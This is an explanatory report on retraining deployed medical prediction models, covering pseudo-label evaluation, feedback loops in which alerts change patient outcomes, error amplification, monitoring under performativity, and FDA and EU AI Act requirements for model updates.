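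Developers choosing a checkpoint need labels from a source outside the self-training loop. If they score the student against its own teacher's pseudo-labels, the checkpoint that most closely copies the teacher scores best, even where the teacher is wrong.

Self-training can also help estimate accuracy without labels. Baek and colleagues describe ProjNorm, a method by Yu and colleagues that trains a reference model on the pseudo-labels of the model under test and measures the distance between the two models. On damaged photographs, this distance closely tracked accuracy. For a student that had already trained on very similar pseudo-labels, the distance might be small even if those labels were wrong.

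### What unlabelled cases can and can't settle

Garg and colleagues prove that a developer can't work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier at a new hospital without making assumptions about the shift between hospitals, even with unlimited labelled data from the original hospital and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. Those assumptions have to be strong enough to determine P(y|x), the chance of disease given the image, at the new hospital, so no single method can work for every kind of shift.

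Another invented example shows why. Half of the patients at the home hospital have pneumonia. A certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A model diagnoses pneumonia whenever the shadow is present. At the new hospital, the shadow appears on 27% of X-rays.

| | If the shadow means the same as at home | If pneumonia looks the same but is rarer |
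|---|---|---|
| Type of shift | Covariate shift | Label shift |
| Patients with pneumonia | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 81% |
| Share of positive diagnoses that are right | 82% | 33% |

The unlabelled images are identical in both columns, so the developer cannot calculate from them which column is true. Other answers would also be possible under a concept shift. For example, if the shadow at the new hospital were a harmless feature of children's chests, every positive diagnosis could be wrong.

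Unlabelled cases can, however, limit how much a round of self-training has changed accuracy, with no assumption about the shift. Accuracy can change only where the parent and the student give different verdicts, so

−d ≤ Δ ≤ d,

where d is the share of verdicts that differ. If the models differ on 1% of cases, accuracy on those cases can't have fallen by more than one point. If they agree on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the developer can be 95% confident that d is below about 1% for the hospital's patients as a whole.

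This limit is useful only when d, the share of verdicts that differ, is small. If 15% of verdicts differ, accuracy may have risen or fallen by up to 15 points. Even a small d can hide a large loss of sensitivity for a rare disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, a change in 1% of verdicts could affect half of those patients and lower sensitivity by 50 points.

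## What happens when a medical model already in use is retrained, and what must its developer show?

Retraining a medical model on records collected while doctors were using it can make it worse, because its warnings changed what happened to the patients. Estimates of the loss range from less than 2% of AUROC to more than a third of specificity after one retraining. Most of these estimates come from simulations, and they describe performance at the same hospitals over time, not at new ones. US and EU rules cover such updates, but neither requires every retrained model to pass a standard test at outside hospitals.

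### How a correct warning becomes a false alarm

Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients with the same pattern of low blood pressure and abnormal blood tests. Without early treatment, 60 of them would go into septic shock. Because of the alert, doctors give antibiotics early and prevent 30 of those cases. The records now show only 30 cases of shock, so half of the 60 correct warnings look like false alarms.

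A new model trained on these records learns that the pattern carries a 30% risk. If the alert requires a risk of at least 50%, the new model won't flag the next 100 patients, doctors will treat them later, and 60 will go into shock. In general, if the true risk is r and the alert leads to treatment that prevents a share e of the cases, the records show a risk of

r · (1 − e).

The labels are real outcomes rather than the model's predictions, so this isn't self-training in the strict sense. But the old model helped produce those outcomes, and the record doesn't distinguish a prevented case from a false alarm.

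The distortion could be worse at an unseen hospital. If hospital B has no alert and treats such patients later, their risk there is still 60%, but the retrained model would estimate it at 30%. Nobody has measured this effect at a second hospital.

Treatment can also distort records when no model is in use. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, mention a pneumonia model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes high-risk patients whose kidneys stay healthy because a doctor gave them extra fluids, and warns that neither internal nor external validation can detect the resulting bias. That is true if the outside hospital treats its high-risk patients the same way, but if it treats them differently, the bias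 could show up there as poor calibration.

### A simulation on 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining a model on records that its own predictions had altered. They used intensive-care records from the Mount Sinai system in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, divided into ten periods of equal length. A model trained on one period predicted deaths in the next, and the researchers changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted in time. They then retrained the model on the altered records. At every stage, they set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

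The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), covers 130,000 admissions and reports that one retraining reduced the mortality model's specificity by 9% to 39% in relative terms. The table gives the preprint's figures for Boston after one retraining.

| Measure | Model has no effect on patients | Doctors prevent 5% of correctly predicted deaths |
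|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The share of survivors who set off a false alarm therefore rose from 56% to 73%.

That drop is surprisingly large, since preventing 5% of correctly predicted deaths changes the label of fewer than one death in twenty. Preventing far more deaths lowered specificity only a little further. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect, 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths and 0.41 when they prevented 50%.

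Much of the loss may come from a second assumption in the simulation, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called low-risk died because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the model correctly calls 44% of the 900 survivors, or 396 people, low-risk. Neglect then adds about four deaths among patients with low scores. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the hospital has to lower its threshold far enough to flag some of them, which also flags many more survivors. If the "no effect" baseline leaves out neglect, as its description suggests, the 39% figure depends heavily on this assumption. A hospital could check the assumption by measuring whether staff visit patients with low scores less often.

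Vaid and colleagues also simulated a problem that can affect developers who never retrain a model. In the simulation, a hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, and a developer later builds a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. When doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, the records contained 185 fewer deaths. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its AUPRC fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

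Vaid and colleagues tried either dropping the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction or adding a variable that marks them. After retraining, these remedies mostly restored AUPRC but not specificity. Both require a record of which predictions doctors acted on. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that the researchers want hospitals to keep such a record and developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site before installing a model.

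### A smaller estimate from a system in use

Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. To decide whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed doctors and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025). Doctors had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. An alert can change a patient's outcome only if it changes what the doctor does, so many correct alerts probably had little effect on the records.

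Colacci and colleagues used these findings to choose realistic settings for a simulation. The settings that matched the findings most closely assumed that an alert saved the patient 10% of the time. Any single retraining changed AUROC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

This effect is much smaller than the one Vaid and colleagues found, even though the assumed prevention rate was twice as high. The two teams used different patients and models, and neglect may explain part of the difference. The Toronto estimate is arguably more realistic because it started from real alerts, but it comes from one hospital and its final step is still a simulation.

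Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may reduce the damage, but this can overcorrect. In the sepsis example, it would remove 70 of the 100 flagged patients and keep the 30 who went into shock, so the new model would learn that the pattern always leads to shock. Of the 70 removed, 40 really were false alarms, which the model needs to learn from. Keeping older records from before the alert would limit the error.

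### When a wrong prediction comes true

The opposite problem is closer to training on pseudo-labels. A model might wrongly predict that a patient in intensive care will die, leading doctors to switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The next model learns from a record that appears to confirm the wrong prediction. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this error amplification and distinguish it from cases where a correct warning prevents the outcome, because the two problems need different remedies.

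A simple calculation shows how fast it could grow. A model wrongly flags 20% of the patients who would have survived, and all of them die. The next model trains on these records alone and learns to flag patients like them. Its developers set the threshold so that it flags 20% of the recorded survivors, as before. It now flags the original 20% plus a fifth of the remaining 80%, which makes 36%. After k retrainings the true false-positive rate is

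1 − 0.8^(k+1),

or 49% after two and 59% after three. On the records, it is 20% every time.

Adam and colleagues' 2020 study simulated the loop on about 31,000 intensive-care stays in Boston. A logistic regression model started with a false-positive rate of 20%, which kept rising while AUROC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in nearly the same order, but the threshold drifted towards healthier ones. The problem did show up in AUROC for a random forest. When retrained with the loop, it did worse than one not updated since 1997, while one retrained on clean labels did best.

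Both studies include a worst case in which doctors always follow the model and every wrong prediction comes true. Real doctors overrule models, and the 2020 study found that the decline was considerably slower when doctors trusted the model less. The 2022 study found that the decline also depends on which mistakes doctors correct. A model with a 20% false-positive rate and half of its mistakes corrected at random declined less than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections. Random corrections fix some of the confident mistakes, while a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones.

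Developers can limit the loop in several ways:

- Choosing the threshold that maximised F1 on the Boston data gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% led to better long-term performance.
- Simple or heavily regularised models lost less accuracy than large networks, which can memorise the wrong labels.
- Frequent updates did no extra harm when developers kept all the old data, but they did when each update discarded the oldest records. In the 2020 study, retraining only on the past year was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new records system.
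- Dropping every patient whom the model had flagged worked best on the Boston data. Methods that looked for individual wrong labels did no better than chance on a set of credit records.

Dropping flagged patients has a price, because nearly all the new examples of serious illness then come from cases the model missed.

A silent trial can't detect error amplification, because doctors can't act on predictions they don't see. Adam and colleagues suggest comparing the model's sensitivity on the records before and after release. A sudden improvement may mean that its predictions have started to affect the outcomes.

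### Retraining without the loop

Some risks of retraining arise even when a model's predictions haven't influenced treatment. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (April 2026) repeatedly retrained a model on stored glucose readings from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. Nobody had used it in care, so its predictions couldn't have affected the labels.

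The study compared four policies on four datasets, each split into six batches by date. The table gives the average AUROC, which varied slightly between analyses, and the sensitivity gap between groups, in percentage points.

| Training data for each update | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carer's education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
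| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Updating the model with all past data, or a random sample of it, gave better results than never updating it. Bilionis and colleagues write that training only on the latest batch consistently made the gaps between groups worse. But in their averages, that policy had the smallest gap of the four policies for sex. It had the largest gap for age and tied for the largest for income.

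Up to 7% of predictions changed from one version of the model to the next. Unstable predictions were more common for older children (4.2%) than younger ones (1.3%), and for children from poorer homes (5.4%) than those from richer ones (3.6%). With 496 participants, these differences amount to only a few children. The model was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.65 at best, so a better one might behave differently.

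*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a smaller gain from retraining. A model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUROC of 0.875 over the next six years, compared with 0.893 with retraining every six months, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Retraining four times a year brought no further improvement. A developer who avoids all retraining for fear of feedback would miss gains like these.

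### Monitoring a model that changes outcomes

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its measured accuracy no longer clearly shows how good it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated successful treatment of patients flagged by a published model, and the measured AUROC dropped significantly although the model hadn't changed. A hospital that mistook the drop for a fault in the model might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

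A model's AUROC can also rise when its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and with radiotherapy 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of the fast group survive. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive for six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

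van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model with good calibration both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. If treatment had changed anyone's outcome, the old predictions would no longer fit. They conclude that developers should judge a model by its effect on treatment and patients. A comparison of retrained and parent models on past cases, however careful, doesn't measure that.

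In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) look for a way to monitor predictions even when they influence the outcomes they predict, an effect called performativity. They use only patients who received standard care, since extra treatment hasn't changed those patients' outcomes. Most of these patients have low predicted risks, which would make an overall error rate misleading, so Feng and colleagues compare patients with the same predicted risk.

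In the sepsis example, suppose the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of shock and doctors treat 80 of them early. If the model is well calibrated, about 12 of the other 20 should go into shock. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctors' choice is unrelated to who would have gone into shock without early treatment. That condition fails if doctors first treat the patients who look worst. The method can still detect a change in the model's calibration if the resulting bias stays constant over time.

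A model is harder to check when doctors trust it and act on its predictions. If they treat 95 of the 100 patients, only five untreated patients are left to check the model against. In simulations, higher trust generally delayed the detection of a fault. A method meant to correct for treatment by giving more weight to the few untreated high-risk patients never detected the fault when trust was high.

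Feng and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using 2,434 patients in San Francisco. The fixed version set off an alarm in late 2020, possibly because the pandemic had changed which patients had operations. A continually retrained version set off none, and its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. This is mildly encouraging, but monitoring of the retrained version started about ten months later, and both AUROCs are close to chance.

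### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes an AI medical device. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can make planned changes without a new submission if it has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

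The FDA published a draft of its advice in April 2023, a final version in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The impact assessment should compare the device with each modification against the device without any. For a retrained model, this is close to comparing it with its parent. If developers always used the originally authorised version for comparison, the assessment could also catch small losses that add up over several rounds of retraining.

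But the guidance isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. The guidance can't require a developer to retest a model at outside hospitals, report results for each patient group, disclose model-generated training data or compare the model with its parent. A promise to do any of these becomes binding when it is part of a plan that the FDA authorises. The evidence a developer must provide for a retrained model therefore depends on what the developer proposed and what the reviewers insisted on.

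The FDA may issue more guidance. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). In October, it listed AI guidance among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Other countries may also adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators can adopt them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

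### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and addresses feedback loops in Article 15. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence those systems' later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops.

This describes error amplification well, since a wrong prediction enters the records and is then used as training data. It fits the sepsis alert less well, where the output was correct and the treatment changed the record. It is also debatable whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it in the laboratory once a year and releases it as a new version.

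Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices in December 2026.

Article 15 doesn't require developers to disclose model-generated training data or to compare a retrained model with its parent. Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation that describes, where relevant, the source of the training data and how they were labelled. A developer who used pseudo-labels should therefore have to tell the authorities, but not necessarily the hospitals that buy the model.

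### What manufacturers report

Public records on cleared devices contain little of the evidence a hospital would need. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 FDA-cleared or approved AI devices and found no publicly reported testing at more than one site for 93 of them. Some manufacturers may have done such tests without publishing them, and the count predates the current guidance.

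Reports of retraining are even rarer. Bilionis and colleagues note that manufacturers report retraining few approved devices after release, and cite a 2024 analysis of device updates that put the share below 2%. Manufacturers may seldom retrain their models, or may seldom disclose it when they do. Either way, almost no public results show how retraining affects a commercial device at hospitals that supplied none of its data.

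*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that 66% of studies of sepsis models in use didn't report how well the model predicted sepsis after deployment. Of the three that did, one reported that performance improved and two reported that it declined markedly.
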